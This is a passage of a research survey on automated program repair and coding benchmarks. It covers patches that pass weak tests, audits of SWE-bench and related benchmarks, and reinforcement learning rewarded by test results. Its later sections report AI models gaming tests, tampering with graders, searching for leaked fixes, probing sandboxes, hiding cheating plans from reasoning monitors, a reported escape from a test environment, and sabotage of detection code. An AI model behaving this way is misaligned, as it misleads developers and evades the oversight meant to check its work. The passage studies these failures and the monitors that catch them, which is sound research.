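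Heavy sampling can also harm training by supplying bad examples. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of passing and failing answers. Sampling sixteen attempts per problem instead of two gave them about three times as many pairs, but the trained model scored slightly lower (20.7, compared with 21.7 for two attempts). Two likely reasons are false positives and the larger, less stable change a model needs to learn an answer it rarely produces, even if that answer is correct.

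### When more search helps

The most direct remedy is to reduce *q*. If better tests cut *q* from 0.02 to 0.002 in the two-bug example, the share of correct patches among those accepted within 100 draws rises from 51% to 85%. The number of correct patches also rises, from 95 to 108 per 200 bugs, because the search stops less often at a wrong patch before finding a correct one.

A system can use part of its search budget to write tests that help it choose among patches. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a model writes both patches and tests and uses each to judge the other. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each. Even three of each did better than a majority vote among 40 patches. But more tests help only if their mistakes differ from those in the patches. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave a selector 64 candidate programs and tests that rested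 on the same false assumption about the task. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely reduced the selector's wrong choices.

Better ranking helps by improving the choice among patches that pass. Under the formula, success on the hard bug never exceeds 5%, however long the search runs. A perfect ranking would remove this cap, because the system would succeed whenever it had drawn at least one correct patch. That happens 10% of the time with 100 draws and 63% with 1,000.

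Real rankings fall well short of this, but they can be useful. Long and Rinard calculated what a developer would find by reading up to ten passing patches for each bug and stopping at a correct one. For the programs other than PHP, the developer would find correct patches for five bugs after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order, compared with about two bugs after reading 76 in random order. Iyengar found that choosing the highest-scoring answer worked well on one set of mathematics problems, but on a set of science questions it did worse than asking a single language-model judge.

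A stricter check can also reject correct patches. Iyengar found that an agent resolved 32.5% of issues on SWE-bench Verified without a filter. When a language model had to approve the agent's only patch for each issue, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and there was no other candidate. Strict filtering helped when there were more patches to choose from.

Finally, the system can return no patch. In the two-bug example, stopping after 10 draws leaves 81 of the 100 hard bugs without a patch and avoids 66 of the 93 wrong patches that 100 draws would have produced.

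## How often are language-model patches wrong although they pass the tests?

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python issues that OpenAI published in August 2024. The issues are bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's repository from before the developers resolved that issue, and has to change the code to do the same.

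The benchmark then runs hidden tests, including tests that reproduce the issue and regression tests for existing behaviour. A task counts as resolved if every test passes.

The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 that researchers collected from the projects' histories. As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these, three to a task, and removed those with vague descriptions, overly specific tests or unreliable set-ups. These problems make models look worse than they are, but the review wasn't designed to find tests that make models look better by accepting wrong patches.

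### Passing a test that the system wrote

An open issue rarely comes with a test, so many repair systems have a language model write one from the issue's text and use it to check their own patches. Ahmed and colleagues measured how reliable this check is on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one existing tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both using the same language model. They then ran the patches that passed the generated test against the benchmark's hidden tests.

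The 22% failure rate given earlier (50 of 229 patches) was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The rate for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was 33% (58 of 176). Both models are well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

When a patch failed the generated test, the model received the test and the error messages and could revise either the patch or the test. Most patches that passed only after revision were wrong, and they raised the overall failure rates to 25.5% and 35.9%.

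One possible remedy is to hide the test so that the model can't write code to fit it. Ahmed and colleagues tried this by telling the model only whether the test had passed, with and without extra debugging information.

| What the model saw while revising | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrong among newly passing patches | GPT-4o, wrong among newly passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the extra information | 14 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
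| The extra information, but not the test | 13 of 18 | 12 of 17 |
| Neither | 8 of 14 | 11 of 16 |

Fewer patches passed when the model could not see the test, but most of those that passed were still wrong. The sample is too small to show whether hiding the test changes the share of passing patches that are wrong.

In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, showed stored JSON data on its admin pages as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, although JSON requires double quotation marks. The generated test checked exactly this example. After seeing this test, the model wrote a patch that converts the value to JSON and shows the placeholder for an empty field if the conversion fails. The hidden tests include a value that can't be converted to JSON, and they require the page to show it anyway. With the model's patch, the field would look empty to an administrator.

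Revision did produce a small net gain of five resolved tasks out of 449. Eight of Claude's 22 newly passing patches resolved their issue, but one of those eight tasks already had a correct patch, and revision broke two other correct patches.

Better tests didn't help much more. When Ahmed and colleagues showed Claude the benchmark's own tests for each issue, the number of resolved tasks rose from 229 to 243. Of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke some other feature.

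### Passing the benchmark's own tests

Ahmed and colleagues judged a patch correct if it passed the hidden tests, much as Smith and colleagues had done with held-out tests on student programs. But some wrong patches pass hidden tests too, and several teams have tried to count them.

In the earliest of these audits, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers read 251 passing patches that GPT-4 had written for the original SWE-bench and compared each with the developers' own patch. They concluded that 78 of them (31%) had passed only because the tests were weak. Most of the 78 were incorrect or incomplete, and nine changed a different file or function from the developers' patch, which is suspicious but doesn't prove a patch wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, they judged 25 of 112 passing patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

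*SWE-Bench+* reports that GPT-4's success rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97% after corrections, but weak tests account for less than half of that drop. The lower figure also excludes 82 patches for issues whose text or comments already gave the solution, and those patches may well be correct. The 12.47% counts 286 patches, but Aleithan and colleagues left out 35 of them because the logs didn't confirm that every test had passed. Removing only the 78 patches attributed to weak tests from the remaining 251 lowers the success rate from 10.9% to 7.5%.

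Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-tested all 877 passing patches from three repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of each project's tests. They found 68 patches (7.8%) that failed a test the reference patch passes. These failures are fairly strong evidence that the patches are wrong, because the projects' developers wrote the tests and the study excluded failures that concerned only coding style.

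PatchDiff gives a language model both the reference patch and the system's patch and asks it for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the patches.

One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy could raise an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with real ones, but only when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The system's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would accept a point with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff generated a test that creates such a point and expects an error.

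### Different behaviour is not always wrong

That SymPy patch is clearly wrong, but many of the differences PatchDiff found are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

In most of the undecided cases, the issue didn't specify the relevant behaviour. For example, saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib caused a crash because its canvas couldn't be saved. Both the developers' patch and the system's patch stop the crash, but the reloaded figure still has access to its canvas only with the developers' patch. The issue doesn't specify whether it should.

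From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the systems' scores by about six percentage points. The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%, so most of the uncertainty comes from vague issues rather than the sample size.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The models in those studies are old, and SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small fixes. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing patches from recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on five benchmarks. It uses GPT-5.5 agents and is designed not to penalise a patch merely for differing from the reference.

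1. An agent splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
2. It searches the patch for code that no test runs, hard-coded answers and other likely faults.
3. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test, which must pass on the reference patch and fail on the model's patch.
4. Another agent checks whether the task description really requires what the test demands. It may not use the reference patch to decide this.

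TestJack counts a patch as refuted if it fails at least one test that survives step 4. But if the description only implies a requirement, and most models with passing patches ignored it, Yao and colleagues blame the description instead of the patch.

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
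| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The overall rate of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied nearly two thirds of the patches. Without DeepSWE, the rate is 18.6%. DeepSWE's designers wrote its 113 tasks and their tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks take from software projects.

One task in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger changes, is to make a music server keep track of the image files for each album. The first requirement is a new database column to store their locations, but the only graded test checks that the server finds an image called `cover.jpg` in a folder. GPT-5.6's patch passed this test because it included the code that finds the images, but it never created the column, so the server had nowhere to store what it found.

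A patch for another SWE-bench Pro task had to report how many of a user's notes it couldn't move. It always reported one failure, which matched the official test because exactly one note there couldn't be moved. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the model was deliberately gaming the test, since part of the task description could be read as asking for this.

There are reasons to be cautious about TestJack's rates. Yao and colleagues built a reduced version that audits a few patches for each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it refuted 1,863 patches, compared with 1,265 for the full method, and only about half of its verdicts matched the full method's. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. In one DeepSWE task, all 30 passing patches failed a new test because the description allowed two readings, and the patches followed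 one while the reference followed the other.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE and judged 12 of them wrong (0.9%), far below TestJack's 43.5%.

Much of the gap between the two audits seems to come from how much proof each required before counting a difference as a fault. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something the task description states. Two language models then reviewed these differences, and both judged 47 patches wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of the 47, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan calls the result a lower bound. The audit also used a later version of DeepSWE and left out tasks it had already fixed or excluded, so the two audits didn't examine the same patches.

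### What the tests allow when a model tries to cheat

Rajan also asked how easily a model could deliberately get a wrong patch past the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 received 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, along with each issue's tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan instructed it to pass the tests without solving the issue, in up to three attempts.

The model produced passing patches for 14 tasks. On three of them, every passing patch was the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it, so the model had solved the issue despite its instructions. For the remaining patches, another model wrote short programs that ran each patch and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix. By this measure, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable.

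Some of these patches are plainly degenerate. One checks which functions are running and changes its behaviour only if it finds the names of two particular tests. Another, written for a task about reading binary data from a database, returns the word "memoryview" whatever the data, because that is what the test expects.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer and stronger model, as the attacker, 57.8% of the tasks were hackable on average over three runs. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what the attacker can see. Without the lines from the reference patch, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix.

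Here too, a patch that gives a different result from the reference isn't always wrong. In one issue, a Django function was supposed to return nothing when it receives an empty list of fields. The reference returns nothing for any empty collection, while the model's patch does so only for an empty list, the only case mentioned in the issue. Rajan labelled this patch borderline. The rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 if we count only differences on inputs stated in the issue. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

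None of these rates measures how often a model produces a wrong patch when it is trying to fix the bug. Rajan looked for a connection in the results of 134 systems on the same tasks. The systems' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because a task that nobody can pass can't be hacked either. Among tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass in some way, there was still some evidence that the systems solved hackable ones more often, but the effect was modest.

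Repairing a benchmark doesn't necessarily stop wrong patches from passing its tests. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks for its second version. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 look for hacks in 100 of the remaining tasks, and it found them in 23. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### Wrong patches in training data

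SWE-smith, a project that creates tasks by planting bugs in real Python code, released 5,016 records of an agent's work that it had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. It included only records in which the agent's patch passed the tests. Rajan compared a sample of these patches with the reference fixes, leaving out patches that matched the reference and taking at most one per task.

Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and classified 60 as wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless, and 18 as undecided. The harmless differences were in things like formatting or the order of results.

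No person labelled any of these cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first reviewer had marked as wrong, and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate of wrong patches is 10.5% if one reviewer's verdict is enough and 6.4% if both must agree. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did.

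Some of the wrong patches would have been hard to produce by accident. One recognises the random numbers the test will generate and returns answers from a table. Others look more like ordinary mistakes, such as one that loads only 400 of the 589 components it should.

The same method gave 5.4% for another public training set, R2E-Gym, and a separate check of 384 patches from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces gave 2.3%. So most accepted examples in these collections seem sound, though the probes could have missed faults.

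### Tests that reject correct patches

The audits above examined patches that passed the tests. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked at the opposite error, correct patches that fail. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were likely to have problems, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark.

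In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests passed only with a particular implementation. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a Python code checker, to include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that are missing from the description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

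A model can still pass such a test if it has memorized the developers' fix. One Django task needs a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name around that time. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of reference patches from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations on 484 of the tasks, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

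OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit by AI agents and a human researcher found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers found 34.1% broken. These figures include both tasks whose tests reject correct patches and tasks whose tests accept wrong ones. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the audit with agents did so in 4.1%.

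Some of the patches that Ahmed and colleagues counted as wrong may have failed only because a hidden test was too strict. Yao and colleagues report that the success rate across their five benchmarks falls from 50.6% to 33.2% after TestJack's refutations. Their calculation removes passes they consider undeserved but doesn't add back any correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected. They state that they assume the official tests never demand more than the task description does, but OpenAI's audits show that this is often false.

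### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counted | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 229 and 176 patches that passed a generated test | The patch fails the hidden tests | 21.8% and 33.0% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | Readers judge the patch incorrect or incomplete | 22.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | The patch fails another of the project's tests | 7.8% |
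| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | A new test separates it from the reference | 29.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877, estimated partly from a sample of 77 | It fails the project's tests or a reader judges it wrong | 11.0% |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | The patch fails a new test of a requirement | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 passing patches, five benchmarks | The same | 34.4% |
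| Rajan | 1,344 passing patches, DeepSWE | It differs on a stated requirement and three model reviews call it wrong | 0.9% |
| Rajan | 49 tasks under attack by Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 | At least one passing patch differs from the reference | 22.4% and 57.8% |
| Rajan | 873 patches in training data | The patch differs on a case the issue describes | 19.4% |
| Rajan | The same 873 | A model also judges it wrong | 6.9% |
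| OpenAI | 138 often-failed tasks, SWE-bench Verified | The tests or the description are seriously flawed | 59.4% |
| OpenAI | 731 tasks, SWE-bench Pro | The task is broken, in either direction | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Some of these rates are shares of patches and others are shares of tasks. A task is hackable if a single wrong patch can pass the tests, even if nearly every patch that models submit for it is correct. The rates for hackable and broken tasks therefore don't measure how often patches are wrong.

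The error rate in studies that count patches depends heavily on how they define an error. Wang and colleagues got 7.8%, 11.0% and 29.6% from the same 877 patches by using different definitions. Counting every difference from the reference as an error gives too high a rate, because many differences are harmless. The rate is probably too low if several reviewers must agree that a patch is wrong.

The share of passing patches that are wrong also depends on the kind of task. TestJack refuted 7.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified but 43.5% on DeepSWE, where the tasks are longer and have more requirements that tests can fail to check. For ordinary submissions to SWE-bench Verified, estimates based on running the patches range from about 7% to 11%, if undecided cases count as correct.

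Newer models probably write better patches, but that may not fully explain why the rate of wrong patches that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified fell from 22.3% for GPT-4 to 7.6% for GPT-5.6. The two studies used different methods, and newer models may also have memorized more of the reference patches. A patch written from memory will tend to behave like the reference and pass any test based on it.

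## What happens when passing the tests becomes the training reward?

The wrong patches in SWE-smith's records were training examples for a model to imitate. Developers also train coding models by reinforcement learning, using test results as the reward. An early repair network called RewardRepair used test results more cautiously, and the difference helps explain why the later method encourages cheating.

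### RewardRepair changes how much each mistake counts

A neural repair model usually learns by comparing its output with the developers' fix, token by token. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the developers' tokens a low probability. Cross-entropy doesn't measure what the code does.

*Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bug in a Java mathematics library. The developers' fix contains `-0.5 * dim`. A patch with `-dim / 2d` gives the same result, but its loss is 0.4224. A patch with `-d * dim` doesn't compile, because there is no variable called `d`, yet its loss is only 0.1157, since it differs from the fix by one token.

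RewardRepair first trains in the usual way on about 3.5 million pairs of broken and fixed code. It then adds a second stage, using 123 bugs from programs that it can compile and run. In this stage the network writes a patch, and the system checks the patch and gives it a reward *R*. The loss becomes

new loss = (1 − *R*) × cross-entropy

| What the checks find | *R* | Cross-entropy multiplied by |
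|---|---|---|
| The patch is identical to the buggy code | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| It doesn't compile | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| It compiles but fails the developers' tests | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| It passes those but fails additional generated tests | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| It passes both sets of tests | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The additional tests, which a test generator derives from the developers' fixed program, are there to catch overfitting patches.

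With these rewards, the loss of the patch that doesn't compile rises to 0.139. The loss of the equivalent patch falls to 0.169 if it passes all the tests. The broken patch still has the lower loss, but by much less than before.

The reward only changes the size of each correction. Cross-entropy still compares the output with the developers' fix, so every correction moves the network towards that fix. If the network deletes a feature and the tests pass, it gets a smaller correction than it should, but training doesn't push it to delete features again.

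The second stage raised the number of bugs with a correct patch from 193 to 207, out of 901 in four Java collections, a modest gain but from only 123 training bugs. On average, 45.3% of RewardRepair's 30 highest-ranked patches for each bug compiled, compared with 39% for CURE, an earlier system. The two systems differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Ye and colleagues also compared 7,400 candidate patches from before the second stage with 7,400 from after it. The number adding an `if` condition rose from 1,852 to 2,316, and the number adding a `return` rose from 1,123 to 1,554. Kali used edits like these to disable code, but they also correctly fix many bugs. For one bug in the Closure compiler, RewardRepair added an early `return` exactly as the developers had. The counts don't show how many of the other patches overfitted.

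### A reward of 1 for a passing test suite

Reinforcement learning on software tasks rewards a model for passing tests, without comparing its fix to the developers' fix. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, builds its tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. As in SWE-bench, the model works on the repository as it was before the change, and the result is evaluated by running the tests.

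Researchers call one complete attempt, including every command and edit, a rollout. Its reward *r* is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't.

Many training methods then compare several rollouts of the same task. In a simple version, rollout *i* out of *n* gets the score

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*

Training makes the steps of a rollout more likely if the rollout's score is positive and less likely if the score is negative. Suppose the model writes a genuine fix in one of eight rollouts, hard-codes the tested answers in another, and fails the tests in the other six. The average reward is 0.25, so the genuine fix and the hard-coded patch both score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and training reinforces them equally.

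If the bug is too hard for the model and only the hard-coded patch passes, the average falls to 0.125 and the patch scores 0.875. This rule therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet solve correctly.

A large training run also gives rare shortcuts many chances to appear. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a run that produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, for coding and other tasks. A shortcut that occurred in one in 100,000 rollouts would have appeared about a thousand times. Break-It-Fix-It also fed accepted repairs back into training, but for only two rounds.

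### Three ways to earn the reward

A model can fit its code to the tests, as in the version of `larger` that stores the tested answers. This is easiest when the model can read the tests, but it can also use the task description to guess what they check.

It can also change the tests, or the program that runs them and reports the result. GenProg did this by accident when its patches crashed the PHP interpreter and the test harness recorded a pass. Language models can do it deliberately. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported early evidence from a frontier reasoning model. During training on coding tasks, the model found general ways to make the grading program report success without doing the work, and this cheating spread across the training tasks.

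The model often stated its plan to cheat in its written reasoning. A weaker model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. But when Baker and colleagues penalised the model for stating such plans, it learned to leave them out and still cheated after heavy training.

The remaining way to earn the reward is to find the existing fix. Most training tasks come from public projects whose developers have already fixed the bug, and a copy of the fix may be online or left in the repository's history by mistake. A patch found this way is usually correct, so even a perfect test suite would accept it. This still harms training because the model is rewarded without learning to write a fix, and the next bug may not have one to find.

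### Looking for an answer that isn't there

Developers can remove the known copies of the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would still look for a copy. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nine models tried each task three times in an environment with no network access, no later versions of the code and no permission to change files.

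Nearly every model still looked for the answer, usually after starting with honest work and getting stuck. Gui sorts the searches into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a model looks for later changes in the project's history. At the next, it looks for deleted history in the version-control system's internal storage. At the highest, it searches the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests, or probes the barriers around the environment.

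Harder tasks tended to draw attempts from more models. The two tasks that drew none were very simple: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a standard label for an image format. In one run on a difficult Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere on the machine. It searched several places before planning a repair.

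Gui considers this a shortcut learned from training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't train any models, so it can't show where the behavior came from. Programmers also look for an existing fix when they are stuck, and a model could have learned this from human examples.

Gui classes some fairly ordinary behaviour as severe, such as listing the installed libraries. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered only one category, on a build-failure task where Gui agrees that inspecting the installed packages was reasonable. Gui didn't test any GPT or Qwen models.

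The sandbox held in Gui's experiment, but other sandboxes have failed. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

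### How often shortcuts paid off in Qwen's training

The Qwen Team examined how Qwen-Turbo behaved on its training tasks. It had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and turned off network access where a task didn't need it. An automated reviewer then checked each rollout and labelled suspicious behaviour. 59.99% of rollouts passed their tests.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate of those rollouts | Share of all passing rollouts |
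|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 26% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | 20% |
| Writing a patch with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% | 8% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.25% | 41.47% | 6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | 3% |
| Looking up a fix outside the repository | 7.03% | 61.69% | 7% |
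| Retrieving material that contains the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | 5% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. For example, 30.00% × 51.62% is 15.5% of all rollouts, or about a quarter of the 59.99% that passed.

Only the two kinds of retrieval had above-average pass rates. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that securing the environment had reduced the benefit of the other shortcuts. But models also tend to take shortcuts on hard tasks, as Gui found, and rollouts on those tasks pass less often whatever the model does. A fairer test would compare rollouts with and without the shortcut on the same task. All the correlations between behaviour and success are weak, and the strongest is −0.113.

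A behaviour can earn rewards even when it passes the tests less often than average. In about a quarter of the rewarded rollouts, the model had fitted its code to the visible tests. Some of those patches may have been correct, since the reviewer labelled how the model had worked and didn't judge whether the patch was right.

### A judge for tasks and a monitor for rollouts

The Qwen Team added two safeguards. The first is a judge, a language-model agent that screens tasks before training. It explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what it asks for.

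Some of the tasks were very poor. Some descriptions were a few words with no context, and others referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked something unrelated to the task or required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which falls when a judge gives false positives or misses true ones. The judge was best at comparing tests with descriptions when it was given the developers' fix and some worked examples. With that set-up, it scored 81.2% on the comparison and 90.8% on clarity. Clarity is easier to assess because the judge doesn't have to work out from the code which behaviour the tests cover.

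The second safeguard is a monitor that tracks the model's actions during training. The tests examine only the final state of the repository, so a downloaded fix gets the same reward as an identical one that the model worked out itself. The monitor can tell them apart because it has a log of the commands, network requests, opened files and edits that led to each patch. If a rollout matches a known pattern of cheating, such as searching for the original pull request, the monitor reduces its reward.

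During training, another agent periodically reads a sample of recent rollouts, mostly ones that passed the tests or set off the monitor, and looks for new shortcuts. The team adds those that recur to the list of patterns.

The Qwen Team measured the effect on three benchmarks by comparing a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. A patch that passes the tests counts as a "hacked" resolution if its rollout set off the monitor and a "clean" one if it did not.

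| Benchmark | Clean, without → with monitor | Hacked, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

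The last column is the sum of the two before it. The monitor lowered the model's usual score, which counts every pass, by almost eight points. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that cheated in 38% of its rollouts.

The increase in clean resolutions doesn't necessarily mean that the monitored model was better at fixing bugs. It cheated far less often, but about 61% of its rollouts with no detected cheating passed, compared with about 65% without the monitor. This comparison may slightly understate the monitored model's ability, because its rollouts without cheating include more of the hard tasks on which the other model would have cheated.

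"Clean" also means only that this monitor found nothing. The training penalised whatever the monitor could detect, so it may have favoured shortcuts the monitor missed. A clean patch can still be wrong, because an ordinary mistake that passes weak tests leaves no suspicious commands in the log. The log also doesn't show whether the model memorised the fix before training on the task. Gui counts a memorised fix as honest work, but it is little evidence that the model can repair an unfamiliar bug.

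*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also supports looking at more than test results. It gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language-model judge was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

### Does this training damage the model?

Weak tests could make a model worse at repairing bugs, or they could make it more willing to cheat in general.

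When the Qwen Team trained a model only on tasks that the judge had approved, the model's repair scores rose on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified. But the judge removes tasks with vague descriptions or tests that reject correct patches, as well as tasks with weak tests, so the gain can't be credited to stronger tests alone. Tasks that the model never solved were also much more likely to be of poor quality, so part of the gain may have come from not wasting attempts on them.

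The training run without the monitor is more worrying because its pass rate could stay high while its share of clean resolutions fell sharply late in training. This shows that the reward had stopped measuring honest repair, but it doesn't show whether the model had lost the ability to repair bugs or just used it less often. Running that model in an environment with no shortcuts would help to determine which.

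Gui cites a related finding from the coding company Cursor that most of one frontier model's successful patches came from recovering the existing fix. The model's score dropped substantially when Cursor blocked access to the web and to the project's later history.

The main evidence that cheating spreads to other behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing a test suite. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs.

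MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it showed much less of the other misconduct. So the harm seems to depend partly on whether the training presents the shortcut as forbidden. If that is right, rewarding an incorrect patch that passes weak tests by mistake may damage a model's general behaviour much less than rewarding a deliberate cheat, even though both get a reward of 1.

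InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to commit more serious misconduct. A separate experiment, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, trained models on examples of cheating that did little harm. The models then cheated more in situations where cheating required causing serious harm and avoiding oversight. The experimenters call this "some evidence" and warn that the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

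The effect is stronger in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study how cheating develops. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce cheating through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry cheating over from one problem to another. In experiments where models learned from examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. A developer who tested only one of these families could misjudge the risk.

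Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When they saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record. Systems that let agents read each other's past attempts may therefore need to remove cheats as well as mark them as failures.

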